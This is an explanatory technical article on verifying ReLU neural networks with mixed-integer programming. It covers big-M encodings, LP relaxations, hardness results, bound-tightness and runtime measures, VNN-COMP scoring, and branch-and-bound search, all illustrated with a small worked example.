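# Partial and full exact solving in neural network verification with mixed-integer programming

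## What is verified, and how a ReLU network becomes a mixed-integer program

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network's output stays within stated limits for every input in a given region. The region usually contains infinitely many inputs, so testing them one at a time can't prove this. Much of the interest in verification comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs that the network misclassifies even though they differ only slightly from one it classifies correctly. Researchers have proposed many defences, but those that looked successful at publication have often been defeated by a new class of attacks (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017, *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*), so the failure of known attacks is weak evidence that no attack exists.

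Proofs are also useful where a network controls a machine. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes the speeds and courses of the aircraft and a nearby intruder and issues an advisory. They proved, among other properties, that the advisory is always "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away.

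A ReLU network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer and adds a constant. In every layer except the output layer, the neuron then passes the result v through a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns max(0, v). The bend in the ReLU at zero is the only nonlinear part of the network. Linear programming, which optimises a linear function under linear inequalities, can therefore nearly describe the network, and mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which adds variables restricted to whole numbers, can describe it exactly.

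### The property as a bound on one number

The most studied property is local robustness. A classifier scores every class and predicts the one with the highest score. For an input x₀ that the network classifies correctly, the region around x₀ contains every input whose coordinates each differ from those of x₀ by at most ε. The network is locally robust at x₀ if the true class keeps the highest score throughout this region. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified robustness, expresses this as one minimisation problem for each other class. The quantity minimised over the region is the margin, which is the true class's score minus the other class's score. If all these minima are positive, no input in the region changes the prediction. A classifier with ten classes gives nine such problems.

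The subtraction is linear, so *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) appends it to the network as one more layer. Every query then has the same form: a network with a single output that must not cross a given value. The verifier can either minimise or maximise, since negating the output turns one problem into the other.

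The following network is small enough to check by hand. It is a variant of one that Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025), in *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, use as an illustration. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, two ReLUs and one output z:

- a = x₁ + x₂
- b = x₁ − x₂
- z = 2·ReLU(a) + ReLU(b)

The property to prove is that z is at most 4.5. The quantity 4.5 − z plays the part of the margin.

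### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if it never reports a property as proved when some input in the region violates it. It is complete if, given enough time, it either proves the property or finds a violating input for every query.

Incomplete verifiers check a larger, simpler set that contains every output the network can produce. If the whole set stays within the limit, so does the network. If part of it crosses the limit, the query is unresolved, because that part may contain only outputs the network cannot produce. Complete verifiers check the exact set of possible outputs. The complete verifier of Tjeng and colleagues resolved every test image for one classifier trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. With changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, it found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the images and certified the rest as robust.

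That result depended on the verifier having enough time. Tjeng and colleagues observe that a complete verifier under a time limit behaves like an incomplete one and resolves only a fraction of the queries, though a longer limit lets it resolve more. An undecided instance is a query that the verifier has neither proved nor refuted when the time runs out. Solvers also round numbers as they calculate, which can affect soundness. Li and colleagues cite two groups who found that some nominally complete verifiers are unsound under floating-point arithmetic, in a way that an adversary could exploit.

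### Stable and unstable ReLUs

A ReLU is active when it returns its input unchanged and inactive when it returns 0, and it is linear in either state. It causes difficulty only when some inputs in the region make it active and others make it inactive.

Suppose the verifier has proved that the value v entering a ReLU satisfies LB ≤ v ≤ UB for every input in the region. LB and UB are the activation bounds. If LB ≥ 0, the ReLU is always active and its output y equals v. If UB ≤ 0, it is always inactive and y = 0. In both cases the ReLU is stable. If LB < 0 < UB, the verifier has to treat the ReLU as unstable, although loose bounds can straddle zero even when the true range of v does not.

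The way to get activation bounds that requires the least computation is interval arithmetic, which carries a lower and an upper limit forward through the layers. For the upper limit of a weighted sum, it multiplies each positive weight by its input's upper limit and each negative weight by its input's lower limit, and adds the products. For the lower limit, it swaps the two input limits. A ReLU then replaces any negative limit with 0.

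In the example, interval arithmetic gives both a and b the range from −2 to 2, so both ReLUs are unstable. Their outputs lie between 0 and 2, so z is at most 2·2 + 2 = 6. This bound is sound but does not prove that z stays below 4.5. The ranges for a and b are exact, since x₁ = x₂ = 1 gives a = 2, and x₁ = 1 with x₂ = −1 gives b = 2. But z = 6 would need a and b to equal 2 at the same time, and x₂ cannot be both 1 and −1. The bound on z is loose because interval arithmetic computes a separate range for each neuron and does not account for the inputs they share.

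### The exact encoding

A mixed-integer program keeps those connections. It has a variable for every input and for the value before and after every ReLU. Each weighted sum becomes a linear equation, such as a = x₁ + x₂, and the input region becomes a set of linear inequalities. A stable ReLU adds the equation y = v or y = 0. For an unstable ReLU the program needs one extra variable δ, which may take only the values 0 and 1, and four inequalities. In the form that Tjeng and colleagues use, these are:

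- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ v
- y ≤ UB · δ
- y ≤ v − LB · (1 − δ)

These inequalities reproduce the ReLU. With δ = 1, the last inequality becomes y ≤ v. Together with y ≥ v, this gives y = v, and since y ≥ 0, v cannot be negative, which is the active state. With δ = 0, the third inequality becomes y ≤ 0, so y = 0, and y ≥ v then means that v is not positive, which is the inactive state. At v = 0, either value of δ is feasible and the output is the same. Every feasible point of the program therefore corresponds to a computation of the network and vice versa, so the optimum of the program is the true extreme value of the output. The program with one binary variable for every unstable ReLU is the full MILP.

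The constants LB and UB switch inequalities off. When δ = 1, the third inequality becomes y ≤ UB, which excludes nothing as long as v never exceeds UB. When δ = 0, the fourth becomes y ≤ v − LB, which is harmless because v never falls below LB. Any constants sufficiently large in magnitude would work, which is why this is usually called a big-M encoding. Some earlier verifiers used a single constant M, the larger of −LB and UB, in both inequalities. Tjeng and colleagues keep the two bounds separate because tighter constants make the program easier to solve.

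If the bounds are too narrow, the program excludes some of the network's behaviour, so a proof from it can't be relied on. Bounds that are too wide keep the program exact but make it looser when the solver relaxes it. Sälzer and Lange (2022) note in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* that finite bounds are guaranteed to exist in general only if the specification bounds every input.

The example has two binary variables, which give four combinations of states. Once both states are fixed, z is a linear function on part of the input square, and finding its maximum there is an ordinary linear program.

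| ReLU(a) | ReLU(b) | z | Largest value of z |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | 3x₁ + x₂ | 4, at x₁ = x₂ = 1 |
| active | inactive | 2x₁ + 2x₂ | 4, at x₁ = x₂ = 1 |
| inactive | active | x₁ − x₂ | 2, at x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1 |
| inactive | inactive | 0 | 0 |

The exact maximum is 4, so the property holds with 0.5 to spare.

### Relaxing the binary variable

Four cases are easy to check, but the number doubles with each additional unstable ReLU. The LP relaxation avoids splitting into cases by keeping all the inequalities and letting each δ take any value from 0 to 1. Every feasible point of the full MILP remains feasible and new ones are added, so the maximum either stays the same or rises. If the relaxed maximum is within the limit, the property holds. If it is not, Zhang and colleagues explain, the verifier has to return "unknown", because the violating point may exist only in the relaxation.

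What the relaxation adds has a simple shape. Fix a value v between LB and UB and ask how large y can now be. The third inequality caps y at UB·δ, which rises as δ grows. The fourth caps it at v − LB·(1 − δ), which falls as δ grows, because LB is negative. The most permissive δ is therefore the one at which the two caps meet:

UB·δ = v − LB·(1 − δ), which gives δ = (v − LB) / (UB − LB).

This value always lies between 0 and 1, so the relaxation allows it. Putting it back into the third inequality gives

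y ≤ UB · (v − LB) / (UB − LB).

The conditions y ≥ 0 and y ≥ v are unchanged, and any y between them and the new cap is feasible with the same δ. With δ eliminated, the feasible set in the plane of v and y is a triangle with corners at (LB, 0), (0, 0) and (UB, UB), whose two lower sides are the ReLU itself. Liao and colleagues, who prove the equivalence this way, call it a folklore result. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, had written the triangle's three inequalities directly, without any binary variable, for a verifier named Planet. Researchers therefore often call the triangle the Planet relaxation.

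For both ReLUs of the example LB = −2 and UB = 2, so the cap is y ≤ v/2 + 1. Substituting it into the output gives

z ≤ 2·(a/2 + 1) + (b/2 + 1) = 3 + a + b/2 = 3 + 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂,

and the right-hand side is largest at x₁ = x₂ = 1, where it equals 5. The relaxation improves on the 6 of interval arithmetic because it still knows that a and b depend on the same inputs, but 5 is above 4.5 and the property remains unproved. Of the three calculations only the exact one settles it.

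At the relaxed program's solution, x₁ = x₂ = 1, the whole excess of 1 comes from the neuron with input b. Here b = 0, so the true ReLU output is 0, but the relaxation sets δ = ½ and allows an output of 1. The other neuron has input a = 2, at the right-hand corner of its triangle, where the relaxed output is correct.

The triangle is loosest at v = 0, where its cap exceeds the true output by −LB·UB / (UB − LB). This gap grows as the bounds widen. If the example used bounds of −10 and 10 instead of −2 and 2, the full MILP would still give 4, but the relaxed maximum would rise from 5 to 17.

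The looseness is considerable on networks of practical size. According to Li and colleagues, the perturbation radius that a layer-by-layer LP relaxation can certify is usually 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the radius that complete verification certifies. Part of this loss is unavoidable when each ReLU is relaxed separately. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes the triangle as the convex hull of each ReLU "treated independently", which is the smallest convex set that contains the graph of y against v. This set does not reflect how v is computed from several inputs. Anderson, Huchette and colleagues include that information in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018). Their formulation is tighter and still has one binary variable for each ReLU, but it needs exponentially many inequalities. In the example,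 their relaxation would already give 4, since it forces ReLU(b) to be 0 at the corner x₁ = x₂ = 1. It happens to do so in this network, which has one hidden layer and two inputs, but there is no such guarantee for deeper networks.

### Why the exact problem is hard

Katz and colleagues stated in 2017 that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. More precisely, the NP-complete question is whether the region contains an input that violates the property. A claimed violation is quick to check, but an algorithm that always found one quickly could also quickly solve many other problems that have no known fast method. Sälzer and Lange accepted the claim but found gaps in both halves of the proof.

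To show that violations are quick to check, Katz and colleagues proposed guessing the violating input and running it through the network, but they gave no argument that a suitable input can be written down with reasonably few digits. Sälzer and Lange later guessed the state of each ReLU instead. Once the states are known, the remaining problem is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time.

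Both proofs show hardness by translating a 3-SAT formula into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "X or Y or not Z", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies all of them. The network's inputs are real numbers, so the construction must force each one to be 0 or 1. The component meant to do this in the original proof also accepts every value in between. Sälzer and Lange replace it with ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½), which equals the distance of x from ½. For x between 0 and 1, this distance reaches ½ only at 0 and 1. Another ReLU for each clause subtracts from the output whenever the clause fails. With n variables, the network's output can reach n/2 if and only if some assignment satisfies the formula. The construction needs only one hidden layer and one output, so hardness does not depend on depth.

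Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, prove that approximating the maximum of a ReLU network within any multiplicative factor is also NP-hard. They also show that listing all the regions on which the network is linear, the most naive exact method, is essentially optimal in the worst case. This second result assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture that 3-SAT cannot be solved in less than exponential time. For a network with ℓ layers, n neurons in each hidden layer and d inputs, the number of regions can grow like n to the power (ℓ − 1)d.

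These statements describe the worst case and concern only unstable ReLUs, whose state is open. A stable ReLU adds one equation and no case distinction. With k unstable ReLUs there are at most 2ᵏ linear programs to solve, regardless of the number of stable ones. Sälzer and Lange derive from their proof that the problem takes polynomial time when the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit. Tjeng and colleagues cite the large share of provably stable ReLUs as one reason they could handle networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs. A network's size is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Liao and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, with a limit of 2,000 seconds per image. It left half the images undecided on an MNIST network with 500 ReLUs but none on a network with 107,496 ReLUs that was trained to be easy to verify, though the larger network classified only 29% of its images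 correctly to begin with.

For networks without such training, the full MILP is exact in theory but may never finish. Liao and colleagues also gave it 10,000 seconds per image on the 500-ReLU network, and it proved 40% of the images robust, while the upper bound from attacks was 90%. The LP relaxation finishes, but its bound may be too loose, as in the example, where it gives 5 and the limit is 4.5. The alternative is to use binary variables for some of the unstable ReLUs and triangle relaxations for the rest. In the example, a single binary variable, on b, lowers the bound from 5 to 4. This approach helps on a large network only if a comparably small set of ReLUs matters and finding them takes less time than the full search. Otherwise, it is better to solve everything exactly and risk reaching the time limit.

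## How bound tightness and time to an answer are measured

A bound is tight when it lies close to the true extreme value. Papers on verification report tightness, the number of queries settled and the time taken, and the same methods can rank differently on each measure.

### Measures of tightness

The uncertainty of a neuron is the width of its computed bounds, UB − LB. Liao and colleagues average it over a layer of m neurons:

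average uncertainty = (1/m) · Σ (UBⱼ − LBⱼ)

In the two-neuron example, a and b both range from −2 to 2, so each has an uncertainty of 4, and the layer's average uncertainty is also 4. The measure needs no exact solution, so it can be used on networks where the full MILP never finishes, but it depends on scale. Multiplying the weights and the constant that enter a ReLU by 10, and dividing the weights that leave it by 10, doesn't change the network's output but makes the neuron's uncertainty ten times larger. Average uncertainty is therefore suitable for comparing two methods on the same layer, but not for comparing different networks.

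Relative bound tightness compares a relaxed bound with the exact one. Badilla, Goycoolea and colleagues (2023), in *Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks*, write B̂ for the bound from the LP relaxation and B for the bound from the MILP, and compute

relative bound tightness = |B̂ − B| / (|B| + 10⁻¹⁰)

The small constant only prevents division by zero. Despite the name, a lower value means a tighter bound. In the example, the LP relaxation gives 5 and the exact maximum is 4, so the value is 0.25. But the ratio becomes erratic when B is near zero. For the margin 4.5 − z, the exact minimum is 0.5 and the relaxed minimum is −0.5, so the same error of 1 gives a value of 2. The MILP used to compute B also may not finish. Badilla and colleagues allowed one hour per bound and used the solver's dual bound if it had not reached the optimum by then. A dual bound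 is valid but may be loose, in which case the measured distance is usually too small.

The distance to verify is how far the output bound is from the value that would prove the property. For a property "z is at most c", it is the proved upper bound on z minus c. A negative distance means the verifier has proved the property.

| Method | Proved range of z | Uncertainty | Relative distance from exact maximum | Distance to verify z ≤ 4.5 |
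|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 0 to 6 | 6 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| LP relaxation | 0 to 5 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Full MILP | 0 to 4 | 4 | 0 | −0.5 |

The MIP gap measures how far a MILP solver still is from finishing. The solver holds two numbers: the dual bound, which no solution can beat, and the value of the best solution it has found. Solvers commonly compute

MIP gap = |dual bound − best solution| / |best solution|

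When a solver starts on the example, its LP relaxation gives a dual bound of 5 at x₁ = x₂ = 1. Running the network on that input gives a feasible solution with z = 4, so the gap is (5 − 4)/4, or 25%. The solver has already found the maximum at this point, but it hasn't yet proved that no input gives a value above 4.

A small gap is neither necessary nor sufficient for verification. Suppose the best solution found so far is z = 2 and the dual bound is 4.4. The gap is 120%, but the bound already proves the property z ≤ 4.5, so the solver could stop. If the best solution is 4 and the dual bound is 4.03, the gap is below 1%, but the bound does not prove z ≤ 4.02. Counting instances with small gaps therefore measures progress towards the optimum, not how many properties are decided. The choice of measure can affect how methods rank. Badilla and colleagues solved the most instances to optimality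 with exact activation bounds, but when they counted instances with a gap below 1%, LP bounds, which take less computation, did better in some ranges.

### Why a tighter bound may change no verdict

The verdict depends only on whether the proved lower bound on the margin is negative, as Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024) note in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*. In the example, going from interval arithmetic to the LP relaxation lowers the upper bound on z from 6 to 5, but the property remains unproved because both bounds exceed the limit of 4.5. If the limit were 5.5, the LP relaxation would prove the property, and computing the exact maximum of 4 would not change the verdict.

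On real networks too, a bound can tighten without verifying the image. Liao and colleagues ran partial MILPs on one image from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, using the convolutional network CNN-B-Adv. Raising the number of opened ReLUs from 45 to 60 tightened the bound, reducing the distance to verify from 0.384 to 0.315, but the distance was still positive and the image remained unproved at every setting.

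An average can hide one failing bound. A ten-class image gives nine output bounds, and all nine must be on the right side of the limit for the image to be proved. For the same image, with 14 opened ReLUs, Liao and colleagues list nine distances that average −3.16. Eight are negative but one is 0.639, so the image stays unproved, and tightening the other eight further would not help.

For neurons inside the network, the size of the improvement matters more, because narrower activation bounds make every later relaxation tighter. A bound that reaches zero has an additional effect, because it makes the ReLU stable and removes its binary variable. Narrowing a neuron's bounds from [−0.1, 2] to [0, 2] does this while reducing their width by only about 5%, whereas narrowing [−2, 2] to [−1.5, 1.5] reduces the width by 25% but leaves the ReLU unstable.

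### Verified, falsified and undecided

Papers report the shares of queries that a verifier verifies, falsifies or leaves undecided at the time limit. Robustness experiments usually have a fourth group, the images that the network misclassifies even without perturbation.

Attacks set an upper limit on how many images any sound verifier could prove robust. CNN-B-Adv classifies 78 of the first 100 CIFAR-10 images correctly, and Liao and colleagues report adversarial examples for 16 of these, so at most 62 can be robust. α,β-CROWN verified 42 of them within 2,000 seconds each, which leaves 20 undecided.

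The true number of robust images is between 42 and 62. Some of the 20 undecided images may have adversarial examples that the attack missed, and a stronger attack that found them would lower the upper limit. This uncertainty matters most when the undecided share is small. If a verifier leaves 8% of images undecided, the share of robust images it failed to verify could be anywhere from 0% to 8%.

The denominator of a verified percentage also needs checking, because the same 42 verified images are 42% of all images, 54% of the correctly classified ones and 68% of those that survived the attacks.

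### Time, and what to do with time-outs

The mean runtime over solved queries alone is misleading, since a verifier can lower it by giving up on difficult queries. Most papers therefore include time-outs and count each as the full time limit. PAR-2 (penalised average runtime with a factor of 2), a measure used in SAT solver competitions, counts each time-out as twice the limit.

Suppose two verifiers each receive 10 queries with a limit of 300 seconds per query. Verifier A solves 6 queries in 5 seconds each, and Verifier B solves 8 in 100 seconds each.

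| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | 6 | 8 |
| Mean over solved queries | 5 s | 100 s |
| Mean with time-outs | (6·5 + 4·300)/10 = 123 s | (8·100 + 2·300)/10 = 140 s |
| PAR-2 | (6·5 + 4·600)/10 = 243 s | (8·100 + 2·600)/10 = 200 s |
| Solved with a 30 s limit | 6 | 0 |

On the same runs, A has the better mean but B has the better PAR-2. The factor of 2 is a convention. With a general penalty factor k, A scores 3 + 120k and B scores 80 + 60k, so B scores better when k exceeds about 1.28.

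The time limit affects the comparison as much as the penalty does. B also has the better plain mean once the limit exceeds 385 seconds, provided neither verifier solves anything more in the extra time. With a limit of 30 seconds, B solves nothing and A does better on every measure.

A cumulative plot removes the need to choose a single time limit. It shows how many queries a verifier has solved within each time t. A's curve jumps to 6 at 5 seconds and stays there, while B's stays at 0 until 100 seconds and then jumps to 8. The curves cross at 100 seconds, so A is the better choice for limits below that and B from there on. This comparison assumes that a verifier would behave the same under a shorter limit, which is false if it adapts its strategy to the time it has.

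The plot also doesn't show which queries each verifier solved. If the six queries A solved are among the eight B solved, running A for 5 seconds and then B on the remainder solves eight queries with a mean of 84 seconds and a PAR-2 of 144, better than either alone. Liao and colleagues' verifier, Hybrid MILP, works this way. It runs α,β-CROWN for 10 or 30 seconds, then applies a partial MILP to the images still undecided.

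When many queries time out, the mean time mostly reflects the time limit. On the MNIST network with 500 ReLUs, α,β-CROWN left half the images undecided at the 2,000-second limit and averaged 1,026 seconds per image. The time-outs account for 1,000 of those seconds. The same calculation can help check published numbers. For an MNIST network with eight layers of 100 neurons, Liao and colleagues report a mean of 930 seconds in one place and 1,163 in another. The higher figure is probably right, because 58% of images were undecided at the same limit, and those time-outs alone should add about 1,160 seconds to the mean.

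### Rules and results of VNN-COMP

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers under common rules every year since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) sets out the rules on time, scoring and hardware, which the 2026 competition kept almost unchanged.

An instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. The benchmark's proposer chooses the time limits, which may total at most six hours. For example, a benchmark could have six instances with an hour each or 100 with 3.6 minutes each. The organisers measure how long each tool takes to start and adjust the time limits to account for this.

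A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and a time-out, an error or "unknown" earns nothing. The organisers then rescale the points on each benchmark so that the best tool receives 100, and add up each tool's rescaled scores. Neither year's rules gave a bonus for answering faster within the time limit, so the ranking uses neither mean runtime nor PAR-2.

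The rules let teams choose among three types of rented Amazon machine, which are matched on cost but not on speed. One has 64 virtual processors and no GPU. The other two have GPUs, one with 8 virtual processors and the other with 32.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The table shows the regular track, which contains the benchmarks that at least half of the participants voted for. The highest possible score rose from 1,600 in 2025 to 2,400 in 2026 because the number of benchmarks grew from 16 to 24. For 2025, the table uses the scores that Kaulen and colleagues computed without numerical tolerance.

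| Verifier | Score 2025 | Score 2026 | Proved 2026 | Falsified 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | – | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 |
| SuperSimple | – | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 |

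α,β-CROWN won both years and solved about 94% of the 3,373 instances in 2026. SuperSimple is the most informative entry for judging how hard the instances are. Its author built it as a deliberately minimal baseline that runs an attack, then bound propagation, and then gives up. It still solved 46% of the instances, including 85% as many falsifications as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. Nearly half the instances therefore need no search at all, and the tools differ mainly in what they can prove.

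These scores are a poor guide to the value of exact MILP solving. The competition ranks whole tools, and α,β-CROWN combines bound propagation, branch and bound and cutting planes, with a MILP formulation for smaller networks. The limits are also short. The regular track's total budget of 132.2 hours comes to about 141 seconds per instance, whereas Liao and colleagues allowed up to 10,000 seconds. (Two benchmarks in the 2026 statistics have budgets of 15.0 and 11.5 hours, well above the six-hour cap.)

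A benchmark with 12 instances has the same weight as one with 1,080, so a single instance in the smaller benchmark can count 90 times as much as one in the larger.

In 2025, the same counterexample could violate the property on one machine and satisfy it on another because of rounding. Kaulen and colleagues published two rankings, one with no tolerance and one that accepted violations within 10⁻⁶. The tools in fifth and sixth place in one ranking were reversed in the other. In 2026 the organisers required the input to satisfy its constraints exactly. An output within 10⁻⁴ of a violation earned full points, but could not be used to mark another tool's proof as wrong.

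Wrong proofs are harder to catch because, when tools disagree, a claimed proof stands unless someone produces a valid counterexample. SobolBox samples inputs without trying to cover the whole region, yet it had the third-highest number of "proved" properties in the 2025 ranking without tolerance, at 1,122. Its developer describes such answers as unsound, so the proof counts in these results include some claims that were accepted only because nobody refuted them.

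### Threats to a fair comparison

Outside the competition, different methods often run on different hardware. In the experiments of Liao and colleagues, the partial MILP used 20 processor threads while α,β-CROWN ran more than 4,096 threads on a GPU. Their running times are not directly comparable, and the ratio between them changes with the machine. MILP solvers gain little from a GPU, so a comparison on GPU-heavy hardware tends to favour bound propagation. Using hardware that costs the same to rent is a reasonable compromise, though prices also change.

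Papers also differ in which time they count. Badilla and colleagues gave each verification problem one hour and did not deduct the time spent computing activation bounds. That is sensible if someone reuses the bounds for many queries, but for a single query it favors the method with the longest preparation.

The choice of images is another source of error. On CNN-B-Adv, attacks show that the verified share can be at most 62% on the images of Liao and colleagues and 65% on those that Zhang and colleagues used, so the second set is slightly easier. The images alone could explain a difference of two or three points between verified shares from the two papers. Selection can have a larger effect. The proposers of a VNN-COMP benchmark on vision transformers removed every image that an attack could falsify or a simple verifier could prove. For another benchmark, the proposer ran α,β-CROWN for up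 to 1,000 seconds per query and included, for each network, three instances on which it had timed out. Such sets are good for separating strong tools, but the shares solved on them are a poor guide to results on ordinary test images.

Small samples add random error. If a verifier solves a share p of n randomly chosen images, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 100 images and a share of 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends about 10 points in each direction. At a share of 10%, the standard error is 3 points and the interval extends about 6 points each way. Liao and colleagues used the first 100 images of each dataset, which is not a random draw, so these figures are only a rough guide to the whole test set. Badilla and colleagues ran ten instances per configuration, which gives a standard error of 16 points at a share of 50%.

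Comparisons on the same images are more reliable than these intervals suggest, because only the images on which the verifiers disagree affect the difference. On CNN-B-Adv, α,β-CROWN left 20 images undecided and Hybrid MILP left 11. If Hybrid MILP decided nine images that α,β-CROWN did not, and the reverse never happened, chance alone would produce a split this uneven about 0.4% of the time. If the counts were twelve and three, it would do so about 3.5% of the time. Telling these cases apart requires per-image verdicts, which VNN-COMP publishes for every tool. A difference of one percentage point on 100 images is a single image, which is too little to rank the verifiers.

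Authors usually choose the time limits themselves. On the MNIST network with 500 ReLUs, Hybrid MILP took 46 seconds per image on average. That is 22 times faster than α,β-CROWN with a 2,000-second limit, but more than twice as slow as α,β-CROWN with a 30-second limit, which averaged 18.9 seconds. Raising the limit from 30 to 2,000 seconds reduced the share of images α,β-CROWN left undecided only from 55% to 50%, compared with 13% for Hybrid MILP. Hybrid MILP therefore decided more images under either limit, but its claimed speed-up here depends almost entirely on which limit is used.

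## Solving the full program: cost, time limits and cheaper exact encodings

A full MILP with k unstable ReLUs has up to 2ᵏ combinations of ReLU states. A solver rarely has to check them all, because it can often prove that a group of combinations contains no solution better than the best found so far. The number of groups it can discard largely determines whether a query takes seconds or reaches the time limit.

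### How the search proceeds

The standard method is branch and bound. The solver first solves the LP relaxation of the whole program, which is the root of a search tree. If a binary variable has a fractional value in the solution, the solver creates two nodes, one with the variable fixed at 0 and one with it fixed at 1, and solves the relaxation of each. It also keeps the best true solution found so far, called the incumbent. The solver closes a node when its relaxation is infeasible, when its relaxed solution is a true solution, or when its bound is no better than the incumbent's value. In a maximisation, the dual bound is the largest bound among the open nodes, or the incumbent's value if that is larger.

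In the two-neuron example, the root relaxation gives a bound of 5 at x₁ = x₂ = 1. Running the network on that input gives an incumbent of 4. The binary variable for a is 1 and the one for b is ½, so an ordinary MILP solver would branch on b. A verifier with its own branching rule might start with a instead, for example because a has the larger output weight.

| Order | Node | Bound on z | Result |
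|---|---|---|---|
| b first | root | 5 | split on b |
| | b active | 4 | closed |
| | b inactive | 4 | closed |
| a first | root | 5 | split on a |
| | a active | 5 | split on b |
| | a inactive | 2 | closed |
| | a active, b active | 4 | closed |
| | a active, b inactive | 4 | closed |

The search takes three nodes if it splits on b first and five if it splits on a first. Splitting on a first helps little because all the error at the root comes from b, and that error remains in the node where a is active.

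Solvers also add cuts, which are linear inequalities that every true solution satisfies but the current relaxed solution violates. A cut lowers the bound of a node without splitting it, but it makes the linear program larger at that node and, usually, at every node below it.

### Stopping before the search ends

Suppose the time runs out after the first split. If the solver started with b, the dual bound is 4 and the property z ≤ 4.5 holds. If it started with a, the dual bound is still 5 and the instance is undecided. Both bounds are sound because the nodes together cover every combination of states and each node's relaxation never underestimates the maximum within it. The largest of the nodes' bounds is therefore a valid upper bound whenever the solver stops, though more time may lower it.

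The incumbent is a value that the network reaches, so it can refute a property but can't prove one. A verifier that treats the incumbent of an unfinished run as the maximum is unsound.

For the same reason, a verifier can stop before finding the optimum, as soon as the dual bound is within the limit or the incumbent is beyond it. If the property were z ≤ 3, for example, the first incumbent would refute it before any branching.

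Verifiers can build this into the program by adding the violation as a constraint and checking only whether a solution exists. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) does this with the commercial solver Gurobi, set to focus on finding feasible solutions and to stop at the first one. If the program is infeasible, the network is robust. However, a feasibility run that reaches its time limit returns only "unknown", whereas a maximisation stopped early returns a dual bound, which may be useful elsewhere, for instance as an activation bound.

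### MIPVerify

In 2017, Tjeng and colleagues showed with their verifier, MIPVerify, that exact search could handle far larger networks than earlier complete verifiers could. MIPVerify was two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest change that causes a misclassification. Its main idea was to do as much work as possible before the search starts. It computes activation bounds with interval arithmetic and calls an LP solver only for neurons that remain unstable. It also drops every class whose highest possible score is below the lowest possible score of another class, which removes binary variables from the encoding of the maximum over classes.

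On an MNIST network trained to be easy to verify, with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, this preparation took 3.44 seconds per image and the search took only 0.08 seconds. The solver explored a mean of 1.91 nodes and a median of 0, so at least half of the images needed no search tree.

Tjeng and colleagues then removed one feature at a time. Using linear programming for every neuron, without trying interval arithmetic first, raised the total time from 3.52 to 7.77 seconds. The search was much more sensitive to the region over which the bounds were computed. Computing bounds that were valid for any image, rather than only for images near the one being verified, kept the program exact but raised the mean search time from 0.08 to 56.47 seconds and the mean number of nodes to 650.

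These times depend heavily on how the network was trained. *SART* (Xu, Zhang and Du, 2026) reports that MIPVerify reached a 2,000-second limit on 20% to 47% of images on six fully connected MNIST networks with 250 to 1,800 ReLUs.

### Tighter inequalities

One way to shorten the search without giving up exactness is to keep the same binary variables and strengthen the inequalities around them. For the neuron b = x₁ − x₂ with output y, every input in the square satisfies

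y ≤ 1 − x₂.

If b is positive, then y = x₁ − x₂ and x₁ is at most 1. If it isn't, then y = 0 and x₂ is at most 1. The relaxed solution at x₁ = x₂ = 1 has y = 1, so it violates the inequality. Adding this single cut to the root relaxation gives

z ≤ 2·(a/2 + 1) + (1 − x₂) = 3 + x₁ ≤ 4,

and the search ends without branching.

The cut belongs to the family that Anderson and colleagues derived. Take a neuron v = Σ wᵢxᵢ + c. Let pᵢ be the end of input i's range at which wᵢxᵢ is largest, and qᵢ the end at which it is smallest. For every subset S of the inputs,

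y ≤ Σ wᵢ·(xᵢ − qᵢ·(1 − δ)) over i in S, plus (c + Σ wᵢpᵢ over i not in S)·δ.

If interval arithmetic supplied LB and UB, this is the big-M inequality y ≤ UB·δ when S is empty, and y ≤ v − LB·(1 − δ) when S contains every input. The cut above uses S = {x₂}. A neuron with n inputs has 2ⁿ such inequalities, but the solver does not have to list them. Each input contributes one of two terms, depending on whether it is in S. For a given relaxed solution, choosing the smaller term for each input gives the most restrictive inequality, so the solver can find the best cut for a neuron in one pass over its inputs.

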